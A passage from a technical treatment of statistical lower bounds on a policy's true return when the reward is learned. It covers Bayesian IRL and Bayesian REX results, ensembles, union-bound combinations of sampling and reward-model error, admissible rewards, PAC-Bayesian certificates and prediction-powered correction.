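The Hoeffding-style bound is uninformative in all three columns because it exceeds 10, the most that any policy can lose. That limit holds because the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. According to Brown and Niekum, this bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the VaR bound gives after one. The formula in their appendix gives 102 for these settings rather than 142.59, which would about halve the number of demonstrations needed but barely change the comparison.

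The 98% accuracy was obtained under favourable conditions. The true rewards were drawn from the uniform prior, the demonstrators were optimal, and the likelihood was set for nearly optimal demonstrators (c = 100). Under these conditions, a posterior quantile should have about its nominal coverage when averaged over the rewards.

In another experiment, Brown and Niekum deliberately worsened the optimal policy by replacing its action with a non-optimal one in up to 64 of the 81 states. With one demonstration, the accuracy of every bound except the 0.99-VaR fell as the number of changes grew. With nine, accuracy stayed above 95% even for the worst policies. The Bayesian guarantee doesn't cover these policies, because it applies to policies chosen from the data alone, and Brown and Niekum used the true reward to choose the bad actions.

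In the driving task, the worst-case bound ranked the only safe policy last. The 0.95-VaR bound on policy loss, computed from the same single demonstration, ranks the policies correctly. It is 0.85 for the safe policy, 1.09 for the one that ignores other cars, and 2.44 for the one that tries to hit them. But the task has no true reward, so it tests the bound's ranking but not its coverage.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

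The value of c is an assumption, and a wrong value can invalidate the bound. Brown and Niekum repeated the grid-world test with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. For c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, the bounds often fell below the true policy loss. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations.

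The direction of this error follows from the likelihood. Suppose a demonstrator takes the better of two actions 90% of the time. The log odds are 2.2, which the model sets equal to c times the difference in Q. The difference is therefore 0.44 at c = 5 and 0.044 at c = 50. A team that overestimates the demonstrator's reliability thus infers that the observed mistakes reduce return only slightly. The constraint on the weights keeps the posterior from shrinking every difference this way, but the posterior still shifts toward rewards under which those mistakes have little effect. It then also understates the effect of similar mistakes by the evaluation policy, so the upper bound on that policy's loss is too low.

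A low c is safer but makes the bound looser, and at c = 0 the demonstrations have no effect. Brown and Niekum leave the choice of c for a particular demonstrator to future work. They also delete repeated state-action pairs, because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. Deleting them may help in practice, but it no longer gives the exact posterior for the full data.

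### Bayesian REX

Planning for every proposed reward is infeasible in an Atari game, where training one agent takes more than ten hours. Bayesian REX avoids this planning by learning from preferences. The likelihood of a reward is the product of Bradley–Terry probabilities over the ranked pairs of trajectories, and computing it requires only each trajectory's return under that reward.

The method trains a neural network on the demonstrations, then freezes all layers except the last. The reward becomes w·φ(s), where φ(s) holds the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the Markov chain samples only w. The feature totals of each demonstration don't depend on w, so the program computes them once. Each proposal then requires a few dot products, and 100,000 proposals take about five minutes on a laptop.

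To bound a policy's return, one runs the policy several times and averages the feature totals to estimate Φ. The sampled weights form the rows of a matrix W, so the product W·Φ gives the policy's estimated return under each sampled reward. The lower bound is the δ-quantile of these returns, which is the 5,000th smallest value for 100,000 samples and δ = 0.05. Bayesian REX omits the order-statistic correction, which would shift this position by only about 113 places if the samples were independent.

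The experiments used 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by the true game score, which gives 66 pairs. But the feature totals of 12 trajectories can differ in at most 11 independent directions, and the network has 64 or 65 features. The comparisons provide no information about the weights in more than 50 directions, where the prior largely determines the posterior. The bound for a policy that behaves differently from all 12 demonstrations can therefore depend mostly on the prior.

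As with policy loss, the scale of the weights is a convention, so the bounds aren't in units of game score and are useful only for comparing policies.

### Results in Breakout and other games

Two versions of the paper give different figures for Breakout. In the 2019 workshop paper, Brown and Niekum trained the features on the rankings alone, sampled 100,000 weights and estimated Φ from 30 rollouts. In the 2020 ICML version, Brown and colleagues also trained the features on self-supervised tasks, such as predicting which action led from one frame to the next. They ran the chain for 200,000 steps, used 100 rollouts, and required the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return. The two versions also normalise the weights differently, so figures can be meaningfully compared only within a version.

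In the table, A to D are increasingly well-trained agents. The next two policies were trained on the posterior's mean reward and its most probable reward, respectively. The idle policy never releases the ball.

| Policy | 2019: mean | 2019: 5% quantile | 2019: true score | 2020: mean | 2020: 5% quantile | 2020: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
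| C | 12.4 | 7.5 | 26.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Mean reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 | – | – | – |
| Most probable reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Idle | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the 2019 version, the quantile ranks all seven policies correctly, although the idle policy has the highest posterior mean, 6,256. In the 2020 version, the idle policy has a higher bound than A, which does score points, and the best policy has the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues suggest that the best policy's bound is low because the best demonstration scored only 32, so the data contain no evidence that the upper layers of bricks are worth hitting.

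The idle policy shows how fragile detecting such failures can be. It produces almost the same frame at every step, so its return is roughly the number of steps times that frame's reward. The 5% quantile is negative only if at least 5% of the sampled rewards give the frame a negative value. A longer run increases the quantile's magnitude but doesn't change its sign. The 2019 bound of −134.9 over 99,994 steps is −0.0013 per step.

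In Seaquest, the 2020 posterior has too few such rewards. The idle policy scores zero, but its 5% quantile is 842.5. No trained agent's quantile exceeds 25.4. Adding one ranked demonstration, a segment of idling labelled as worse than the others, lowered the idle policy's quantile to −578.2. In Breakout, ranking one rollout of the idle policy and one of the best policy changed the idle policy's bound to −13.5 and the best policy's to 289.1. These corrections require someone to notice the behaviour and label it.

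The 2019 version ranked policies poorly in three other games:

- In Enduro, a racing game, the best policy scored 569.7 and had the lowest quantile, −176.5, although the posterior mean ranked it first.
- In Beam Rider, the two policies trained on learned rewards had the highest quantiles, 61.2 and 46.5, but scored less than agent D, whose quantile was 9.6.
- In Seaquest, a policy that scored 570.7 had a higher quantile than agent B, which scored 813.3.

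Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings, so the later version added other training tasks. With the new features, the quantiles rank the trained agents and the idle policy correctly in Enduro and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider, they rank agents A to D and the idle policy correctly but still rank a policy trained on the learned reward too high. In a separate test over 2,000 steps, that policy scored 649 and had a quantile of 38.1, while a policy trained on the true score scored 2,135 and had a quantile of 19.5.

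Length distorts the bounds for ordinary play too. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored 0 but had a quantile of 39.0, because the game lasted 938 steps. Someone who shot only some of the aliens scored 315 in 728 steps and had a quantile of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the order reversed, with 13.8 for the person who hid and 15.0 for the one who shot.

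A quantile of the difference in expected return, w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂), is better for comparing two policies than a separate quantile for each. Every policy in the 2019 Enduro table runs for more than 3,300 steps, so uncertainty about the reward of an ordinary step lowers all their bounds, but much of that uncertainty cancels in the difference.

### When the prior, features or likelihood are wrong

If the model is right, a posterior quantile, unlike most frequentist bounds, stays valid even if the policy was chosen with the same data or the team keeps collecting data until the bound looks good. This is because the 95% applies to whatever data the team ends up with. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses VaR bounds to judge whether a robot has had enough demonstrations. The active-learning method of Brown and colleagues asks the demonstrator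 the questions that should lower the VaR most. Both uses depend on the model, since a posterior that is too narrow will end data collection too soon.

An error in the prior fades as data accumulate, but only in directions that the data cover. In the two-feature example, the posterior standard deviation of 0.41 for gentleness reflects a flat prior. Suppose the team starts instead from a confident prior for that weight, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The gentler policy's 5th percentile then rises from 0.32 to 0.62, which passes the threshold of 0.5, but about 94% of the information about gentleness comes from the prior. If the true weight is 0.1, the policy's true expected return is 0.48, and the team has deployed a policy that should have failed. The team probably could not have detected the error from the comparisons, because a fitted weight of 0.5 is only about one standard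 deviation (0.41) from 0.1.

A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior that is uniform over the weights is not uniform over returns, and changing the features changes which rewards it favours. In Bayesian REX, a network learns the features from the same 12 demonstrations. The quantile doesn't account for errors in those features, and the same is true of other methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer.

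If the likelihood is wrong, more data make the posterior narrow around the wrong rewards, as the ellipsoid did in the previous section. A chain that has not explored the whole posterior adds error. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only relative to their assumptions of good features, a rapidly mixing chain and accurate preferences.

The Atari results can't show how often the bounds fail, because each game has only one true reward and the bounds are not in units of score. The grid-world test with a noisy demonstrator is more informative. A team could repeat it on a simulation of its own task by drawing rewards, generating demonstrations with plausible kinds of mistakes, and counting how often the bound fails for each kind of mistake.

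### Ensembles as a substitute

Training several reward networks from different random starting points is a popular way to approximate a posterior, and it lets the features vary as well as the last layer. Even if the networks were independent draws from the right posterior, five would be too few to estimate the 5th percentile directly. The lowest of five draws lies below that percentile only 23% of the time, and raising this to 95% requires 59 networks. With five, the team has to assume a shape for the distribution. If it is normal, the appropriate bound is the mean minus 2.34 standard deviations.

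Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks on the same games. The ensemble gave the idle policy the lowest quantile in four of the five games, including Breakout and Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But it often misranked competent policies. In Beam Rider, its quantile was −304 for agent D and −120 for the much weaker agent A, and in Seaquest it ranked three better agents below A.

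Part of this comes from how they computed the quantiles. They passed 100 rollouts through each network and took a quantile of all the returns, so the spread includes differences between rollouts as well as between networks. They had shifted each network's predictions to average zero for agent A, so the networks agree exactly on A's expected return, and the −120 reflects only variation between rollouts. Bounding the expected return would mean averaging each network's returns over the rollouts first, then taking a quantile across networks.

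They also tested random dropout, using 50 masks that each switch off a random half of a single network's last-layer weights. Dropout gave the idle policy a higher quantile than agents A to D in three games. In Seaquest, the idle policy's quantile was 10,478.5, while none of the four agents' quantiles exceeded 215. A theoretical objection to dropout is that its spread need not shrink as data accumulate, so it may not measure uncertainty due to limited data.

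Ensembles also need a common zero point, because comparisons don't determine each network's offset and differing offsets increase the spread. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises rewards far from zero during training. It compares two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer on language-model preference data. The Bayesian last layer, the closest relative of Bayesian REX, scored highest in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of small output networks on one training set. For methods that keep the language model frozen, starting from a model already trained to predict preferences worked much better than starting from a general one.

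The calibration results in *RewardUQ* are less reassuring than they first look. On the two models examined in detail, the calibration error of the bounds on preference probabilities was below 0.01 for every method. But this measure counts an error only when a group's average lower bound exceeds the observed frequency of the preference, or its average upper bound falls below it, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every preference would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* also selected settings that kept this error below 0.01 on validation data where possible.

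*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* instead ranks responses by estimated uncertainty and measures the prediction error on the more certain half. This checks whether the uncertainties are in the right order. Multiplying all of them by ten would not change the score, so the test cannot show whether they are the right size, which a lower bound requires.

The training labels can also harm calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that recording only the winner of a comparison gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. It recommends keeping the annotator's stated confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

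Good calibration on single comparisons would still not guarantee a good bound on a policy's return. Suppose a model overvalues each step of a lift by 0.01. If it compares one of these steps with an equally good step that it values correctly, its predicted probability of preferring the overvalued step rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change too small for any of these tests to detect. Over 20 steps the error adds up to 0.2, nearly the whole margin of 0.22 in the 30-rollout example.

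## Combining sampling error and reward-model error in one bound

A lower bound on the true expected return must account for both sampling error and reward-model error. The simplest way is to divide the permitted failure probability δ between the two errors, bound each one separately, and subtract both bounds from the measured mean return.

### Adding the two allowances

Suppose the team can make two statements about the evaluation policy:

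- Ĵ − J ≤ e with probability at least 1 − δ₁, so the learned reward overvalues the policy by at most e.
- M − Ĵ ≤ a with probability at least 1 − δ₂, so the measured mean exceeds the expected learned return by at most a.

If both are true, then J ≥ Ĵ − e ≥ M − a − e. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is false is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The number

L = M − a − e

is therefore a certificate at confidence level 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. The two failures need not be independent, and independence would hardly help. With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.025, it would raise the joint confidence from 95% to 95.06%.

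In the running example, suppose the reward-model error is at most 0.10 with 97.5% confidence. This leaves 2.5% of the total 5% failure probability for sampling error, which raises Hoeffding's allowance for 30 rollouts from 0.223 to 0.248. The last column of the table assumes that the mean of 0.72 and the standard deviation of 0.12 stay the same as the team adds or removes rollouts.

| Method | Sampling allowance, n = 30 | Combined bound, n = 30 | Rollouts needed to reach 0.5 |
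|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.248 | 0.372 | 129 |
| Betting | 0.15 | 0.47 | about 41 |
| Student's t | 0.045 | 0.575 | 7 |

Using the Student's t bound, we would accept the policy after seven rollouts, far too few to reveal a rare catastrophe. The betting bound was 0.59 when we counted only sampling error. With reward-model error included, the betting bound at 30 rollouts is just below the level needed to accept the policy.

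More rollouts reduce a but not e, so they cannot raise any of these bounds above 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. It makes sense to compare M − e with the threshold before running more rollouts.

### Dividing δ

Splitting the failure probability evenly between the two errors is usually close to optimal, though rarely exactly optimal. Suppose both errors are roughly normal. A reward-model allowance of 0.10 at 97.5% confidence corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.051, and the standard error of the 30-rollout mean is 0.022. With normal quantiles for both, an even split of 0.025 each gives a total allowance of 0.143. The best split assigns 0.037 to the reward model and 0.013 to the rollouts, for a total allowance of 0.140.

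The split matters more when one error is much larger than the other. With 3,000 rollouts, the even split gives a total of 0.104, and assigning 0.049 to the reward and 0.001 to the rollouts reduces it to 0.091. δ₂ can be very small without increasing the rollout allowance much, because Hoeffding's allowance grows only with √ln(1/δ₂), and normal quantiles grow about as slowly.

As with the choice of method, the team has to choose the split before it sees the data.

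The team can also set aside a separate share for each further source of error, such as the finite number of posterior samples. With 100,000 independent samples, it could give 0.001 to this error and 0.024 to the reward. It would then report roughly the 2,250th smallest value instead of the 2,400th.

### The missing allowance in Bayesian REX

The worst-case and posterior bounds on reward-model error assume that the policy's feature expectations Φ are known, but in practice the team has only the feature averages Φₙ over n rollouts. In the 2019 version of Bayesian REX, Brown and Niekum treat the averages over 30 rollouts as exact. Their calculation has no term for the number of rollouts, so the same averages from three rollouts would give the same bound. The 2020 version, by Brown and colleagues, also has no such term.

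Game scores give a rough idea of the sampling error. In the 2020 experiments, the policies trained on the posterior's mean reward averaged 390.7 in Breakout (standard deviation 48.8) and 1,118.8 in Space Invaders (standard deviation 483.1). The standard error of a 30-rollout mean is therefore about 2% of the average score in Breakout and 8% in Space Invaders. Returns under the learned reward may vary more or less than game scores do.

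A guaranteed correction is easy to derive for the 2019 version, which scales the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. Suppose each of the k features has a total per rollout that lies in a known interval of width B. As with the demonstrator's feature totals, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over both directions for every feature show that, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, every average is within

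c = B√(ln(2k/δ₂) / 2n)

of its true value. For any weights whose absolute values sum to 1,

w·Φ ≥ w·Φₙ − Σ|wⱼ||Φⱼ − Φₙⱼ| ≥ w·Φₙ − c.

Subtracting the same c from the return under every reward lowers the quantile by c, so the corrected bound is the δ₁-quantile of w·Φₙ minus c.

With 65 features, 30 rollouts and δ₂ = 0.025, the correction is 0.378B. Reducing it to 0.05B would take 1,712 rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality would give a correction of 0.248B for a single fixed reward, so covering every reward at once makes the correction about 1.5 times as large.

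B is the greater difficulty, because the features are neural network outputs summed over a whole game. Suppose each output were between 0 and 1 and no game lasted longer than 1,071 steps, agent D's average game length in Breakout. Then B would be 1,071 and the correction would be 404, while D's posterior mean return is only 21.5. A useful guarantee would need shorter games, discounting, or a method that uses the features' low variance.

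The 2020 version scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1. With 64 features, their absolute values can then sum to as much as √64 = 8. This multiplies the correction by 8, bringing it to 1.65B for 100 rollouts.

### A separate bound for each sampled reward

The correction above protects against every possible reward, including rewards that the posterior practically rules out. A less expensive method puts the sampling allowance inside the quantile:

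1. Sample many reward weights from the posterior.
2. For each sampled w, use the rollouts to compute a lower bound ℓ(w) on w·Φ that fails with probability at most δ₂.
3. Report the δ₁-quantile of these lower bounds.

All the sampled rewards share the same rollouts. With Student's t, for example,

ℓ(w) = w·Φₙ − t√(wᵀSw / n),

where S is the sample covariance matrix of the feature totals. The team calculates Φₙ and S once, and each reward then takes a few multiplications. Rewards that emphasise erratic features automatically receive a larger allowance. With Hoeffding's inequality, the allowance in the Atari case is 0.248B instead of 0.378B, and it doesn't grow with the number of features.

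The result holds with joint probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ over the posterior and the rollouts, provided that the two are independent. To prove this, fix the preference data, let w* be the true reward, drawn from the posterior, and let q be the reported quantile. For any fixed w, the bound ℓ(w) is too high for at most a fraction δ₂ of possible sets of rollouts. Because the rollouts are independent of w*, averaging over the posterior preserves this limit:

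Pr(ℓ(w*) > w*·Φ) ≤ δ₂.

Now fix the rollouts instead. By independence, w* still follows the posterior, so the definition of a quantile gives

Pr(ℓ(w*) < q) ≤ δ₁.

This holds for every set of rollouts, so it also holds on average over them. If neither failure occurs, then q ≤ ℓ(w*) ≤ w*·Φ = J. By the union bound, the probability that at least one failure occurs is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

The independence condition is reasonable for fresh rollouts because, once the policy is fixed, their outcomes depend on the environment and not on people's preferences. The policy itself may depend on the preference data, because the proof conditions on those data.

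The two lifting policies from the earlier example both have a predicted return of 0.72, but one is mainly steadier than the reference and the other is mainly gentler. With δ₁ = 0.025, the posterior quantile is 0.63 for the steadier policy and 0.24 for the gentler one. If the returns from 30 rollouts of each policy have a standard deviation of 0.12 under every sampled reward, the t allowance of 0.045 lowers the bounds to 0.58 and 0.19, so the steadier policy still passes.

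### Joint probability and a guarantee for every reward

This joint guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every reward at once. Suppose the 65 feature totals vary independently, and each of 65 rewards puts all its weight on a different feature. If each lower bound fails exactly 2.5% of the time, the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.975⁶⁵, or 81%. The joint guarantee still holds because the true reward is unlikely to be one of those affected. But if designers revise the reward after seeing the rollouts, they may well favour the feature that happened to do best. The correction c remains valid even then, because it covers all the rewards together with probability 1 − δ₂.

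The posterior part of the guarantee also holds only on average over rewards. Using a confidence set W of rewards avoids both averages. The reported bound is the lowest value of ℓ(w) over all rewards w in W. Whatever the true reward is, W contains it with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and the lower bound computed for it is valid with probability at least 1 − δ₂. When both hold, the reported bound cannot exceed J. The proof uses the sampling bound only at the true reward, so it needs no union bound over features. However, the reported bound is loose because it takes the worst case over W.

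A frequentist sampling bound that holds for each fixed reward also holds on average over the posterior, so combining it with a posterior quantile for the reward gives a bound that holds on average. The combined bound may not hold for each fixed reward, because the posterior quantile may not, so a team that takes its 97.5% for the reward from a posterior cannot claim 95% frequentist coverage for the combined bound.

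### Resampling rewards and rollouts together

Subtracting a separate allowance for each error protects against both errors reaching their limits at once, which rarely happens if the errors are independent. In that case, a joint simulation can give a tighter bound. Each run draws a reward function from the posterior, resamples n rollouts with replacement from the n observed, and calculates their mean return under that reward. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the means from 10,000 runs, so δ doesn't have to be split between the two errors.

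When the errors are normal, their variances add. In the running example, the combined standard deviation is √(0.051² + 0.022²) = 0.056, so the bound is 0.72 − 1.645 × 0.056, or about 0.63, compared with 0.575 for the two-allowance bound with Student's t.

The improvement depends on stronger assumptions, because the method has the weaknesses of both the bootstrap and the posterior. If the team fitted the reward to labels on the same rollouts, the sampling error and reward-model error are not independent. The team should then resample each rollout together with its label and refit the reward every time, which takes a lot of compute for a neural network.

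### Admissible rewards

When the data are logs of another policy, the choice of reward affects sampling error too, because it determines which policy is optimal and how much that policy differs from the logged one. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, search for rewards whose optimal policies the log can evaluate. They assume a linear reward whose weights have absolute values summing to 1, and experts who behave reasonably but not perfectly. A reward is admissible if it meets two conditions:

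- Under this reward, the optimal policy's value is within a chosen factor of the experts' value. A parameter ε sets the factor.
- The lower confidence bound on the optimal policy's value is at least 1 − Δ times its estimated value.

The second condition uses per-decision importance sampling and the empirical Bernstein inequality. To make it linear in the weights, Prasad and colleagues compute an interval for each feature expectation, then use the lower end where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. They present the result as equal to the original bound, but it can be looser, though still valid, because separate intervals ignore that fluctuations in different features can cancel in the weighted sum. The formula and pseudocode for the second condition also reverse the inequality, which would keep the rewards with loose bounds, but the definition in the text is correct.

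A more serious problem is that they absorb the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound into the threshold Δ. For 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.0086 times the range of the individual estimates. It is negligible if the estimates lie between 0 and 1, but it is about 1,100 in the 20-step lifting example, where the largest importance weight is 127,482. The condition can therefore be used to screen rewards, but not to certify a policy.

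The algorithm repairs a designer's proposed reward by repeatedly finding an optimal policy, checking the two conditions, and moving to the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints found so far. It adds random perturbations during the search and averages the results. The search is well behaved when the planner is exact and the feature expectations are known, because the admissible weights then form a convex set. If policies are approximate and features are estimated, the accepted set may not be convex.

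Prasad and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of HIV treatment. The true reward puts weights of absolute size 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on viral load, white-cell count and drug use. Starting from equal weights, the method reached 0.11, 0.57 and 0.32 after 20 iterations. Good bounds were harder to obtain in Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a given height. They needed Δ = 1.8 to keep just three candidate rewards, and with a Δ that large, a policy with a positive estimated value can have a lower bound well below zero.

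They also applied the method to decisions about when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, using records of 6,883 admissions. The reward penalised long ventilation, putting a patient back on the ventilator, and abnormal vital signs while off it. They trained policies on 3,000 admissions and measured effective sample sizes on the rest, using trajectories of about 20 hourly steps.

| Initial weights (duration, return to ventilator, vital signs) | Effective size, initial reward | Effective size, adjusted reward |
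|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 79.9 | 95.6 |

The adjustment increased the effective size in every case. For the reward that penalised only duration, though, thousands of admissions still gave an effective size below 15, half the number of rollouts in the running example.

A reward that is easy to evaluate may still be wrong. Most of the admissible ventilator rewards put a large penalty on abnormal vital signs, which matches clinicians' caution about taking patients off the ventilator. If clinicians are too cautious, the method favours rewards that share their bias, and a lower bound under such a reward does not bound the policy's return under the true reward. For a full certificate, the team would have to assume that a known set of consistent rewards contains the true one, then take the lowest bound over that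 set.

### PAC-Bayesian reward certificates

Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, build the reward-model error into the data before they bound the sampling error. Their setting is a single choice between two treatments. Each patient has a measured reward R between 0 and 1, which may be too optimistic, and an unobserved true reward R*, also between 0 and 1. They assume that a known allowance U, which may depend on the patient, the treatment and R, satisfies

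R* ≥ R − U

for every patient, with probability 1. Because R* is never negative, it is also at least (R − U)₊, which means R − U or zero, whichever is larger. They replace R by this conservative reward throughout, and any lower bound on a policy's expected conservative reward is then also a lower bound on its expected true reward.

The same substitution works for whole rollouts. In the running example, suppose the learned return never exceeds the true return by more than 0.10, and all 30 returns are above 0.10. The conservative returns have a mean of 0.62 and lie between 0 and 0.9, so Hoeffding's allowance shrinks by a tenth and the bound is 0.397. The basic recipe gave 0.372 but limited only the average error, so overvalued and undervalued rollouts could offset each other. Here every return must satisfy the limit.

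PAC-Bayes theory handles the sampling error. It bounds the average performance of a randomised policy, which draws a decision rule from a distribution Q. The analyst fixes a prior distribution Π₀ over rules before seeing the data and may then choose Q using all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

true value of Q ≥ V̂(Q) − K[(KL(Q‖Π₀) + ln(1/δ)) / (ηn) + η/8].

Here V̂(Q) is a doubly robust estimate of the conservative value, η is a positive constant fixed in advance, and KL measures how far Q is from the prior. If every patient has a probability of at least p of receiving each treatment, K is 2/p − 1. The bound is largest when Q is proportional to the prior times a factor that grows exponentially with a rule's estimated conservative value. The paper also proves a version that lets the analyst choose η from the data.

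When treatment is assigned by coin flip, K is 3. If Q equals the prior and η has its best value, the allowance is three times Hoeffding's, or 0.116 for 1,000 patients at 95% confidence. Learning from the data makes the allowance larger. For example, narrowing the prior to a set of rules that holds 1/148 of its probability gives a KL of 5. This raises the allowance to 0.190, and reducing it to 0.10 would require about 3,600 patients.

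### Where the allowance U comes from

In their simulations, Ishikawa and Tamano give the learner a correct U, so the results don't show how to find one. They compare methods by regret, the value lost relative to the best policy. When the reward is equally uncertain for all policies, their method does about as well as the best standard ones. When the measured reward is too optimistic for particular treatments and vulnerable patients, their method has clearly lower regret, especially at high uncertainty.

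In their application to a hospital trial, they derive U from possible disagreement about how much each outcome matters. The trial randomised whether doctors received an electronic alert about a patient's acute kidney injury. The reward weights survival at 0.60, avoiding dialysis at 0.25 and avoiding progression of the injury at 0.15, all within 14 days. They let the first weight vary by up to 0.10 and the others by up to 0.05, provided the weights sum to 1. For each patient, the conservative reward is the lowest value that any permitted weights give.

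A patient who survives without dialysis but whose injury progresses has a measured reward R of 0.85. The least favourable weights put 0.20 on progression, so the conservative reward is 0.80 and U is 0.05. For a patient who dies without dialysis or progression, R is 0.40, the conservative reward is 0.30, and U is 0.10. The worst weights can differ from patient to patient, although any one person's values would give every patient the same weights. This makes the bound looser than one computed from the single set of weights that is worst for the average outcome.

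Over 30 random splits of the data, the learned policy had an average conservative value of 0.904 on held-out patients, compared with 0.905 for never sending alerts and 0.900 for always sending them. Setting U to zero during training also gave 0.904. With standard errors of about 0.001, the trial gives little evidence that the conservative reward improved the policy. These test-set estimates also make no allowance for sampling error, and they describe a deterministic version of the learned policy, while the theorem covers only the randomised one. Ishikawa and Tamano leave the difference between the two versions as an open problem.

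If U has to be learned, the theorem requires a separate calibration sample. If the learned U is valid for all patients with probability at least 1 − α, the combined guarantee has a confidence of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is 95.06% when both error rates are 2.5%. A U that is too large keeps the guarantee valid but can reduce most of the conservative rewards to zero, which makes policies hard to distinguish. If U depends only on the patient and never exceeds R, it lowers every policy's value by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

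### Using the same trajectories twice

The union bound allows its two statements to share data, but each statement must still hold at its stated confidence. Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t assume that the reward used for scoring was fixed before the rollouts were collected. Suppose a team fits a reward network to labels on its 30 rollouts and then uses it to score the same rollouts. If the network memorises those rollouts, it might give them a mean return of 0.72 but give new rollouts of the same policy a mean of 0.40. Hoeffding's bound would then put the expected learned return at 0.472 or more, although it is actually 0.40.

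Preference data can cause the same problem. Adding a ranked rollout of the idle policy improved the Bayesian REX posterior in Breakout. If a team also used that rollout to estimate the idle policy's features, the posterior and the rollouts would no longer be independent, and the proof for the quantile of lower bounds would not apply.

The team could set aside half of the rollouts for testing, which would halve the data available for fitting the reward. With 15 test rollouts and δ₂ = 0.025, Hoeffding's allowance is 0.351. If the reward is linear and its features were fixed beforehand, the team can instead fit the weights and compute the bound on all 30 rollouts, because the correction c covers every choice of weights. On the same scale (B = 1), c is 0.302 with three features and 0.378 with 65. The two allowances are equal when 2k = 1/δ₂, which here means k = 20 features.

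The correction does not cover features learned from the same rollouts. PAC-Bayes bounds can cover more flexible models, but the prior must still be independent of the data. Under Ishikawa and Tamano's theorem, the analyst can fit the policy and the outcome predictions on the full sample. The theorem does not cover tuning U on that sample, because doing so would change the conservative rewards.

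## Correcting the learned reward with a small set of true labels

The combined bounds above subtract an allowance for reward-model error. This allowance comes from a confidence set, a posterior or, in the method of Ishikawa and Tamano, an assumption. A team that can get the true returns of some of the evaluation policy's rollouts can measure the error instead. For example, the robot might perform 2,100 lifts on a dummy. The learned reward scores all the lifts, and a panel of clinicians, whose judgement we take as the true reward, scores 100 of them.

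### The corrected estimate

Let F be a rollout's learned return and G its true return. The team knows F for N unlabelled rollouts, and both F and G for n labelled ones. The corrected estimate is

T = (mean of F over the unlabelled rollouts) + (mean of G − F over the labelled rollouts).

The difference G − F is the residual. The mean of F has expected value Ĵ, the policy's expected return under the learned reward, and the mean residual has expected value J − Ĵ. Their sum is J, so T is unbiased however inaccurate the learned reward is. More rollouts scored only by the learned reward cannot reduce the reward-model error J − Ĵ, but the true labels let the team estimate it, with uncertainty that shrinks as 1/√n.

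The idle Breakout policy had a predicted return of 6,256 and a true score of 0. If the learned reward gives every idle rollout 6,256, then every labelled rollout has a residual of −6,256, and T is 0. An unknown offset in the learned reward cancels in the same way.

The proof requires that both sets of rollouts come from the evaluation policy under the same conditions, and that the team chooses at random which rollouts to label and fixes the learned reward before seeing the labels.

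Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference* into a general method for settings with many predictions and few trusted measurements. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for means as the difference estimator. It also has the same structure as the doubly robust estimate, with the probability of being labelled in place of the behaviour policy's probabilities. They construct a confidence interval by bounding the mean residual and the mean prediction separately, then combining the bounds with a union bound. The interval is valid at any sample size if both bounds are. Their standard algorithms use normal approximations, so coverage is guaranteed only as n and N grow.

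### Why the correction can hurt

Suppose the 2,000 unlabelled lifts have a mean learned return of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the 100 residuals have a mean of −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. We could instead ignore the learned reward and average the 100 true returns, which we assume have a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

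With a 2.5% error probability for each part, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of √(ln 40/4,000) = 0.030 for the unlabelled lifts. Residuals can lie between −1 and 1, which doubles the range, so their allowance is 2√(ln 40/200) = 0.272. The total is 0.302, compared with √(ln 20/200) = 0.122 for the labels alone. The correction makes the bound much worse, and under Hoeffding's inequality it would do so at any sample size unless the team could guarantee a narrower range for the residuals.

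The normal approximation uses the spread of the residuals instead of their range. Its allowance is

1.645 × √(0.05²/100 + 0.12²/2,000) = 0.009,

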